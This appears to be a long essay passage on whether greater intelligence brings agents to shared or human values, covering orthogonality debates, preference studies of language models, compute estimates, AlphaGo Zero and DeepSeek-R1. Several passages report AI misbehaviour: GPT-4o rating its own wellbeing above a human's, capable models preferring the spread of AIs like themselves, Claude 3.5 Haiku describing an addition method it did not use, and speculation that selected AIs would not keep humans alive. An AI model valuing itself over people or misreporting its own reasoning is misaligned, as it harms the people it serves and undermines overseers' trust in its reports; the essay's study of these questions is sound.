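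Her argument from ontology is harder to answer. An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world, and a goal has to refer to something in it. A woman might want her grandmother's ring to keep its original gold atoms, then learn from physics that identical atoms have no individual identities, so there is no fact about which atoms are the original ones. She could give up the wish, or decide that she wanted to preserve the ring's shape or its unbroken history, but physics doesn't determine which she should do. A paperclip maximiser would face the same choice if its best theory of the world contained only fields and no paperclips.

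Many goals easily survive such changes, however. People kept drinking water after learning that it is H₂O. An agent can also limit how far its goal moves by using the old goal to judge which translation is closest. Taylor finds the known methods of translation unsatisfactory but says she would change her mind if someone found a good one. The difficulty also depends on the goal. A revolution in physics is less likely to disrupt a goal about the digits of pi than one about paperclips.

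These arguments make it plausible that values and intelligence are connected in many minds, but they don't show how strongly. Taylor's rough guess is that the two are almost aligned, "3 degrees off", though she admits it is unclear what that number measures.

Wei Dai, a researcher who has long written about AI and decision theory, asked Taylor what follows in practice. If superintelligent agents don't all end up with the same values, and people could recognise only some of those values as their own, he reasoned, then the choice of which agents to build matters as much as ever. He suggested that this puts Taylor closer to Yudkowsky than to Nick Land, who would have people push for more intelligence. He also wondered whether she meant that no superintelligence could share people's present values, so that people would have to choose between keeping their values and building one. His first point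 seems right, because in the example with numbers an agent's starting point still affects whether it ends up at 4 or 7.

### Intelligence as the final goal

Land thinks the change has a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that defends a version of his view, argues that competition turns self-preservation, resources and greater capability from tools for arbitrary ends into ends in themselves, and that intelligence is the highest of these because it improves every other means. If Land is right, every mind that lasted would come to have something close to pure instrumental rationality as its final goal, much as in Hollerith's goal system zero.

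The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that the maximiser would be at a disadvantage against rivals that pursue capability directly. The maximiser has to translate "paperclip" into each new theory of the world, refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against those rivals, all of which takes resources that the rivals can use to grow.

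A small recurring loss would eventually be decisive. If a rival grows by 10% a year and the paperclip maximiser by 9%, the rival is 1,000 times as large after about 760 years. But a one-time loss doesn't compound. If the paperclip maximiser loses 1% of its resources at the start and then grows equally fast, it stays 1% behind. It also doesn't need an exact definition of a paperclip until it starts making them, and before then it can copy whatever its rivals do. The essay admits that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computers "for now", and replies that its motives must also survive reflection and surprises, but doesn't explain why they wouldn't. Competition would eliminate agents that spend their resources too early, whatever their goals, but a patient agent could survive with almost any goal.

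The essay's main example is humans, whose primate drives for status and exploration led them to build rockets and develop category theory. A drive therefore need not keep its original, literal aim as its owner becomes more intelligent. The example is good evidence that goals can broaden, but weaker evidence that they broaden towards intelligence, because people have also used their intelligence to build casinos.

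Training is a kind of selection too, and it doesn't always favour the drives that Land describes. Alparslan and colleagues found that the finished OLMo-3 models they tested showed less instrumental behaviour than the same models had shown after imitation training. However, the models were learning to solve problems and weren't competing for resources.

The essay treats early lock-in as the strongest objection. An agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once, after which it could prevent any competitor from arising. The essay replies that such a ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict. But a paperclip maximiser already has a reason to use intelligence for these things, and with no rivals left, it would face no penalty for doing so only for the sake of paperclips. The essay also argues that an agent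 able to conquer the world would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training, but the agent might not care.

The essay lists results that would count against its theory, including capable models that keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes, self-modifying systems that protect inherited goals, and narrow agents that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence. A lasting early lock-in would make the theory less comforting even if true. These are reasonable tests, but most need systems that compete and rewrite themselves over long periods. One commenter had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on.

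Another commenter pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful parts from competitors, huge numbers of simple, fast agents might outcompete a few intelligent ones. The essayist answered that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This answer works for ants, but simple software might reproduce faster than intelligent agents could react.

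One commenter noted that the theory rules out only very powerful agents with very dull goals, which has no implications for making AI safe. Another expected a reflective AI to value itself above humans in a conflict, and the essayist agreed that peaceful coexistence was unlikely. So neither Taylor nor Land predicts that agents would come to share human values. Taylor's agents end up with different values from one another, and Land's would share a goal that gives them no reason to keep humans alive.

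### Could an agent reason its way to ethical goals?

The philosopher Steve Petersen's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) does lead to something like human ethics. It begins with the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world, or clips that can never hold paper because all the paper has become clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so an agent with a complicated final goal has to learn what that goal is.

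Petersen thinks an agent can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, which means fitting its goals, plans and beliefs together with as little conflict as possible. One objection is that any standard an agent uses to correct its goal seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen replies that coherence is enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. In his example, Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, and seems to have learned something rather than merely switched goals.

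Coherence also has to extend over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Sharon Street described a similar woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, an agent needs to treat its future self's goals as its own.

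Petersen then moves from the agent's own future to other agents in four steps.

1. Software can copy and divide itself, so it has no sharp boundary between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
2. The agent will see that its designers stand in the same relation to it as it does to its successors, so their intentions help to determine its goal.
3. The designers' goals are similarly connected with those of other people.
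4. The agent therefore looks for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing so is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

A paperclip maximiser that reasoned like this would make useful paperclips and leave people alive to use them.

The second step is the weakest. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because it wants those goals achieved, which gives it no reason to adopt its designers' goals. People don't want more children just because they learn that evolution shaped them to have descendants. The designers' intentions would matter if they had defined the agent's goal as "whatever we meant", but then they would have built in the friendliness themselves.

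Coherence also permits too many different sets of values for all agents to converge on one. The traveller could become consistent by reversing any one of three preferences, and people's conflicting goals could presumably be combined in far more ways. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen's answer relies on the agent's beliefs about copies and successors, but Caligula could accept that there are no sharp boundaries between persons and still want them all to suffer.

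Petersen allows an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the agent would have nothing to learn and people "would still be in serious trouble." He gives about a 30% chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical. By comparison, five independent premises that were each 80% likely would have about a 33% chance of all being true. Petersen's estimate seems high, given the problem with the agent's designers.

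### Do more capable language models agree?

In 2025 a team led by the Center for AI Safety looked for convergence in language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible by the formula

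P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a number below z. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% of the choices made by a program that answered at random. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with models' scores on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle like the traveller's. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and to valuing intermediate states by where they were likely to lead.

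More capable models also had more similar utilities. Some of the values they shared would alarm most people. By the original calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The models did not clearly move towards Land's goal either. More capable ones disliked coercive power more, and their liking for other kinds of power did not change with capability. However, the paper's final version reports that more capable models more strongly preferred outcomes that spread AIs like themselves.

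Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converged because the models learned from overlapping text. This could happen even if strong orthogonality were true. Suppose each model's utilities are a pattern learned from the shared text plus random errors of its own. If the pattern and the errors have equal variance, two models' utilities have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If better training cuts the variance of the errors to a quarter, the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, although neither model has discovered anything about what minds in general should want. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarly warns that agreement between models may reflect shared failures rather than shared truth. Testing whether shared text explains the convergence would require training capable models on very different material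 and checking whether their values still converged.

The numbers also depend on how the question is worded. The original prompt asked GPT-4o to choose between two pieces of news, such as people of one nationality or another being saved from a terminal illness. One reader repeated the test and got a rate of about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. When he added that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the rates much closer to 1.

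In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when models estimated what a person would pay for things. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. These are judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

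Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also got less tidy results from a stricter test of coherence in *Incoherent Values?*. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote a sequence of seven versions with steadily more of whatever made the outcome desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% with reasoning turned on, fewer than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 74.3%. Reasoning helped more than size did, raising the smallest model, Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%.

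This test can be too harsh, because one different answer in twenty is enough to fail a sequence. It can also be too lenient, because a model that gave the same answer every time, regardless of the improvements, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, perhaps partly because its choices changed little from one version to the next.

Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not amount to a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred work done after a direct instruction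 to try hard 76.8% of the time. The models may have doubted that the sponsor was real, but they wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. So two models could rank outcomes identically without either working to bring them about.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to testing what models do by making 20 of them carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer. The models also largely agreed on which kinds of question they preferred, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. They liked explaining concepts and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Agreement fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 for professional tasks, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all. When the models had free time, 84% of their essays were contemplative, but with software tools they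 chose quite different activities from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, for instance, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If intelligence alone produced shared values, it would be odd for agreement to weaken when the models had more freedom to act.

Developers also influence which values a model ends up with. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the measured values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models formed tighter clusters in each family's later generations. Training the models to follow instructions tightened the clusters further and moved their centres differently from model to model. This fits obliqueness or strong orthogonality better than the view that all minds converge on the same values as they become more intelligent.

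## Is it cheaper to copy human reasoning and remove what is irrelevant than to build a rational agent from nothing?

Greater intelligence alone probably won't give an agent human values, but engineers could start from minds that already have them. This might also be cheaper than building an agent that is good at reaching its goals from nothing. A simplified emulation of a human mind keeps the useful parts of human reasoning, so its builders wouldn't have to rediscover them.

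### The argument in four premises

1. Nobody can calculate an optimal policy for the real world, so any agent that someone actually builds needs good shortcuts.
2. Human reasoning already contains many good shortcuts.
3. Copying these shortcuts costs less than finding them again.
4. Engineers can cheaply remove whatever in the copy doesn't help in reaching goals, without damaging the rest.

If all four are true, a simplified emulation costs less than an equally capable agent designed from nothing.

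The claim about optimal policies is safe to accept, since the real world allows too many policies to check one by one. People also clearly have good shortcuts. A doctor can narrow hundreds of possible illnesses down to a few within minutes, and a driver can judge a gap in traffic without solving any equations. But these shortcuts suit the problems people have faced, and being able to tell whether a stranger is angry, for example, doesn't help with designing a bridge.

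Whether anyone can tell which parts of human reasoning to remove is a large, separate question. Even if they can, copying might not take less work, because the length of a search depends on how much the searcher learns from each failure. Suppose a safe has ten dials with ten digits each. Someone who has the combination written down needs one attempt, while someone who tries combinations at random, without repeating any, needs about 5 billion on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs an average of 5.5 attempts per dial, or 55 in all.

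So the paper saves billions of attempts if the safe is silent, but only 54 if it clicks. It also doesn't help with a different safe. An engineer who wants to build an agent better than any human partly faces the same problem, because there is nobody to copy the extra ability from.

### Purified agents and copied brains

The economist Robin Hanson described the most literal kind of copying in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is a software emulation of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and build a computer model of each type of cell. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language she can't read. Hanson assumes that without this understanding, engineers could make only modest changes to an em's mind. Employers would get better workers mainly by choosing whom to copy, and he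 expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people.

Jessica Taylor thinks her "purified" economic agents, which show less random deviation than people do, could lead to a world broadly like Hanson's while requiring much less difficult technology.

Estimates of computing requirements support her. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a figure of 1.2 million floating-point operations per second for an electrically realistic model of one neuron. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.) Models that also divide each neuron into compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons, so a full simulation would need about 10¹⁷ operations per second with the simpler model and up to 10²¹ with the more detailed ones. But Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated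 the question for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. If he is right, a full simulation would use between a hundred and a million times more computation than those tasks require.

Random errors are the easiest thing to remove from a copy. If three accountants each make mistakes in 10% of entries, independently of one another, a program that copies whatever at least two of them write will be wrong in at most 2.8% of entries. But if all three misunderstand a tax rule in the same way, the program will copy their mistake. Taylor similarly expects AI systems trained on human data to be better at reducing random error than at providing what a bigger brain would. The original proposal would also remove drives that nearly everybody shares, which averaging cannot do.

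Taylor argues from evolution that capability and human values go together in designs close to the human one. Human values helped our ancestors survive and have children, so a change that damages those values usually damages problem-solving too.

This is convincing about accidental changes but less reassuring about changes an engineer selects. Suppose she tries 100 small random changes to a copied mind.

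| Effect on capability | Effect on human values | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | 90 |
| Better | Worse | 6 |
| Better | Better | 4 |

Suppose an engineer tests a hundred random changes to a copy of a human mind, and finds that capability and values tend to get better or worse together. If the engineer keeps only the ten changes that improve capability, six of those ten could still make the values worse. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely in anything evolution has already tuned, since most random changes would break it. Purifying an agent means choosing changes for their usefulness, so Taylor's correlation between capability and values protects the agent's values less than it first appears to. She acknowledges that removing what looks like damage from a human mind could remove something its values depend on.

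### What human reasoning cost the first time

Evolution found human reasoning by search, so the computation it used gives a rough idea of what searching again might cost. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate starts from the world's 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ between them, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of this in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. (The cheapest neuron model they describe actually gives 10³⁴ operations per second, which would raise the lower total to about 3 × 10⁴¹.)

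In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made several estimates of this kind to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, one estimate assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm, and came to about 10⁴¹ in total. Another assumed that engineers could search for a design more efficiently than evolution did, and that the design would have as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. It came to about 10³³.

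Cotra also estimated that one brain does about 10²⁷ operations between birth and age 32. She raised this to 10²⁸ because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. Carlsmith's rate of 10¹⁵ per second gives a lower figure of 10²⁴, since 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds.

According to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In a forum post, backslashN notes that this figure includes the training that follows pretraining (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

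| What the estimate counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution, simulating every neuron | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Evolution, with worm-sized brains | 10⁴¹ |
| A more efficient search for a design the size of the genome | 10³³ |
| One human brain, from birth to 32 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Less than 10²⁶ |

A model that learns from human text uses roughly as much computation as one person's brain does while growing up, and about 10¹⁵ times less than Cotra estimates evolution used. We would expect this from the efficiency argument, because the text contains knowledge that evolution and thousands of years of culture had already produced.

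However, copying may save much less than a factor of 10¹⁵, because evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of its selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers can also skip some of what evolution produced, such as the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, because they can plug in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding this work could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Building an agent from nothing would then take 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ operations instead of 10⁴¹. The last figure is far less computation than it takes to train any current language model.

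Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed over time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that algorithms for training AI have become about three times as efficient each year, while she had assumed about 1.3 times. Closing a 10¹⁵-fold gap would take 31 years at the faster rate and 132 years at the slower one. But these gains came mostly from models that learn from human text, and may not carry over to agents that learn without it.

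Other considerations suggest that a search would take more computation. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, however rarely that happens. If it happens on one suitable planet in a million, a search that takes 10⁴¹ operations per planet would take about 10⁴⁷ for each success. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them. They add that evolution had a realistic world to test its creatures in, whereas engineers would have to simulate one. They expect a much simpler world to be good enough, and perhaps better, if its designers made it to reward reasoning.

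A successful search might also produce an agent that wants the wrong things. Taylor compares this to breeding animals to solve problems. The animals would have some general ability to think, but would also want things unrelated to the problems.

### Where starting from nothing worked

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned by imitating moves from human games, then by playing against itself. The next year, DeepMind published results for AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

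AlphaGo Zero had a single neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually pointed to a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, DeepMind's training procedure adjusted the network to predict the actual winner and the moves that the simulations had favoured, and the improved network made the next simulations better.

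The network began with random settings, so its first moves were close to random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games and used some hand-built features of Go.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design solely to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Copying people gave the network an early advantage, but human habits seem to have limited how well it played in the longer run.

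AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample, at least for Go, to the premise that copying takes fewer resources. But DeepMind's engineers provided the rules, a perfect simulator, the search method and the type of network, so it wasn't quite built from nothing. Its training also took a lot of computation, which OpenAI estimated in 2018 at a little under 2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about the same, on the order of 10²³. With this amount of computation, AlphaGo Zero mastered a single board game, while GPT-3 learned to write passably about most subjects people write about. The two skills are too different for an exact comparison, but writing would be far harder to learn through self-play.

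### Where it needed a copy to start from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had already learned to predict trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. That makes it a different kind of result from AlphaGo Zero, although the names are similar and people sometimes treat the two as equivalent. "Zero" means that DeepSeek added no worked examples of reasoning after the base model was trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes the rewards as simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct, for instance by running the model's code, and whether the model had set out its reasoning in the required format.

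In its revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The arithmetic of the training method shows why the starting score mattered. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm scores an answer by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

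If a correct answer earns 1 and four of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

If each answer has a chance p of being correct, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. With p = 0.156, this is 93%. With p equal to one in a million, it is about 0.0016%, so the model could learn from only about one group in 62,500. A network that produced random strings of characters would do far worse. Training on human text made the model's answers correct often enough for it to learn from its own attempts.

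Training on text also took most of the computation. By DeepSeek's figures, training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1-Zero took about 100,000. The reinforcement learning needed so little computation because V3 had already learned so much from the text.

DeepSeek then made another model, R1, which learned from more examples. DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand samples of reasoning in a conversational style, produced partly by having people tidy up R1-Zero's writing. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 more samples, selected mostly from the model's own answers, and applied more reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer.

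| | Mathematics competition | Following detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The additional training made almost no difference to the model's mathematics, but it made the model much better at doing what people asked. Both models started from the same base, so the comparison can't show how well either would have done without human text. It does suggest that once a model has a good base and problems with checkable answers to train on, further human examples matter more for doing what people ask than for solving problems.

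### Cheap attempts and clear scores

A beginner gets feedback sooner in Go than in mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned from its first games because it always had an opponent of its own strength, and one side won even when both played badly. A mathematics problem doesn't become easier for a beginner, who gets no feedback until they have nearly solved it.

Self-play isn't always enough, however. StarCraft II, a video game about building armies, also has a simulator and a clear winner. Yet DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the level of top players in 2019, began by imitating human games. A program that acts at random rarely builds a useful army, so it learns little about how to build one from the result of a game.

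Attempts also have to be quick. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. If each attempt took a day, as it might for an agent learning to treat patients, the same number would take over 13,000 years. Many things people want from an agent also have no agreed score. For example, nobody has a rule for checking whether an agent gave good advice to someone in a failing marriage.

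The efficiency argument is therefore strongest where attempts are slow, little can be learned from failure, or success is hard to define, as in most of ordinary life. It is weak for board games, and it may weaken elsewhere as simulators improve. AI companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Kaplan describes training a model first to predict text (pretraining) and then, through reinforcement learning, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. But these companies sell systems that have to talk to people, so they would need human text even if training on it weren't the most efficient way to make an agent good at reaching goals.

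### Does a language model copy reasoning or only its results?

Human text generally leaves out much of the reasoning that produced it. A recipe, for example, records what a cook did, but not the three versions she threw away or how she could tell that the sauce needed salt. A model that predicts human text well has learned what people write, but it may produce that text by a process quite different from theirs.

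In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network computed the approximate size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model generated the schoolbook explanation of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The network had not used that method, so the model had copied the answer and the explanation from people but not the way they add.

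Language models copy more than the results of human reasoning, because people also write down the reasoning itself. A textbook proof gives each step, and a model that learns to predict proofs line by line has to learn which steps follow from which. When it then works through a new problem in writing, it can use those steps to reach the answer. The model has copied a good deal of written reasoning, but this is still much less than an emulation of a person.

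A copy of this kind can also fail to reproduce the way people learn. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens of text, which Cotra calculated would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in almost any job, although it had seen far more about nearly every subject than any human. An exact emulation would presumably keep the human ability to learn a new job in weeks.

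Taylor makes a similar distinction between two ways of using human minds. The first is to treat a mind as a system of parts that each optimise something, and improve those parts. The second is to treat it as a black box and train a machine to predict what it does, as in some proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A black box may be good enough for the efficiency argument, because it can provide useful shortcuts without anyone knowing how they work. But the simplified emulation also requires removing parts. An engineer can at least look for whatever produces envy in a copied brain, while a language model that writes convincingly about envy may have no corresponding part to remove.

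Further training can also add ability without making the copy closer. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it indicates roughly how well the model copied its sources. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The test settings differed between models, so small gaps may not mean much, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is fairly large.

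As more of a model's ability comes from practice, its reasoning may become less human. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, mainly English and Chinese. Few people write like that, but the rewards depended only on the answer and the format, so nothing discouraged such writing. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made the reasoning easier for people to follow but made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

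## Can the irrelevant parts of human reasoning be identified and removed?

R1-Zero's habit of mixing languages is a fault only if someone has to read its reasoning. Most traits an engineer might cut from a copied human mind are also faults only in some situations. Squeamishness about blood slows a surgeon down, but it may make a childminder quicker to take a knife away from a toddler.

A goal distribution would give "irrelevant" an exact meaning. A part is irrelevant if removing it doesn't lower the copy's average success over the goals on the list. Suppose that losing its squeamishness raises the copy's score by 0.2 if it works as a surgeon and lowers it by 0.1 if it works as a childminder. If the copy will be a surgeon with probability w, and otherwise a childminder, the average changes by

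0.2w − 0.1(1 − w)

which is positive only if w is above 1/3. A hospital and a nursery would therefore cut different parts out of the same mind.

Testing the parts one at a time can mislead even when the goals are clear. An accountant may catch errors by rechecking her sums and by feeling uneasy when a total looks wrong. If she lost either habit, the other would still catch most errors, so each would seem irrelevant when tested alone, but the errors would get through if she lost both. Finding such overlaps can require testing parts in combination, and a mind with 30 removable parts has more than a billion combinations.

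An engineer who wants to keep a person's goals and remove only her mistakes also has to tell them apart. If a clerk spends an hour a day chatting, she may be failing to concentrate, or the chatting may be one of the reasons she comes to work.

### Goals, planning and behaviour

Behaviour alone can't settle which it is, as Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

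p(R) = π

where π is the policy she actually follows. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Suppose that Ana, with the penicillin in her hand, always gives it to her sister.

| Ana's planner | Reward for giving | Reward for withholding | What Ana does | What would maximise her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Gives | Giving |
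| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Gives | Withholding |
| Always gives, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Gives | Either |

All three descriptions fit Ana's behaviour. With the reversed planner, Ana wants her sister to die and fails every time. The planner that always gives would fit any reward function, including one that rewards making paperclips. A machine that tried to help Ana by maximising her reward could let her sister die if it chose the wrong description.

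Observers have a milder problem even when they know how someone plans. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose well apart from random errors. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even under this assumption, unlimited data can't show whether the reward function includes the self-cancelling bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell studied.

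In the pharmacy example, Ana might get a reward of 0.81 for setting off and lose 0.9 once she has given or withheld the drug, in addition to the usual 1 if her sister recovers. With γ = 0.9, every policy keeps its value, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she values the errand or only the recovery. But on a day when she knows the pharmacy is closed, she would still set off if she valued the errand, and stay at home if she valued only the recovery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards, up to a constant.

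Observing Ana in more environments doesn't help when her planner is unknown, because an Ana with reversed rewards and a reversed planner would act exactly as the ordinary Ana does in all of them.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy, meaning everything she would ever do, has a million symbols. A few more symbols turn it into an explanation in which she follows that policy as a fixed rule and wants nothing. A different short addition makes her perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for following the policy. Two minus signs can reverse both the planner and the rewards in the correct explanation, leaving her predicted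 behavior unchanged. Preferring short programs won't eliminate any of these three explanations.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to the number they started from. A full account would have to give the strength of the bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ana's policy includes every price she would pay, but not which part of each price is a mistake.

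The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a long explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people really act from goals and planning, the shortest program for Ana's policy may already contain both, and then the fixed-rule explanation would be slightly longer because it is built from that program. He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

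Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, whereas someone who could predict everything Ana did would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes. He compared the two explanations to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a second, complicated one has to be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second is easy to work out from the first. Nobody has found an easy way to work out a person's biases from her behaviour. He accepted that this half of the argument has less formal support.

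Kokotajlo seems right that the paper doesn't prove its claim about reasonable explanations. But even if the shortest program includes Ana's real goals, a program with the exact opposite goals is only two minus signs longer, and a different choice of programming language could cancel so small a difference. Kokotajlo himself suspected, for other reasons, that simplicity wasn't enough.

### Looking inside the copy

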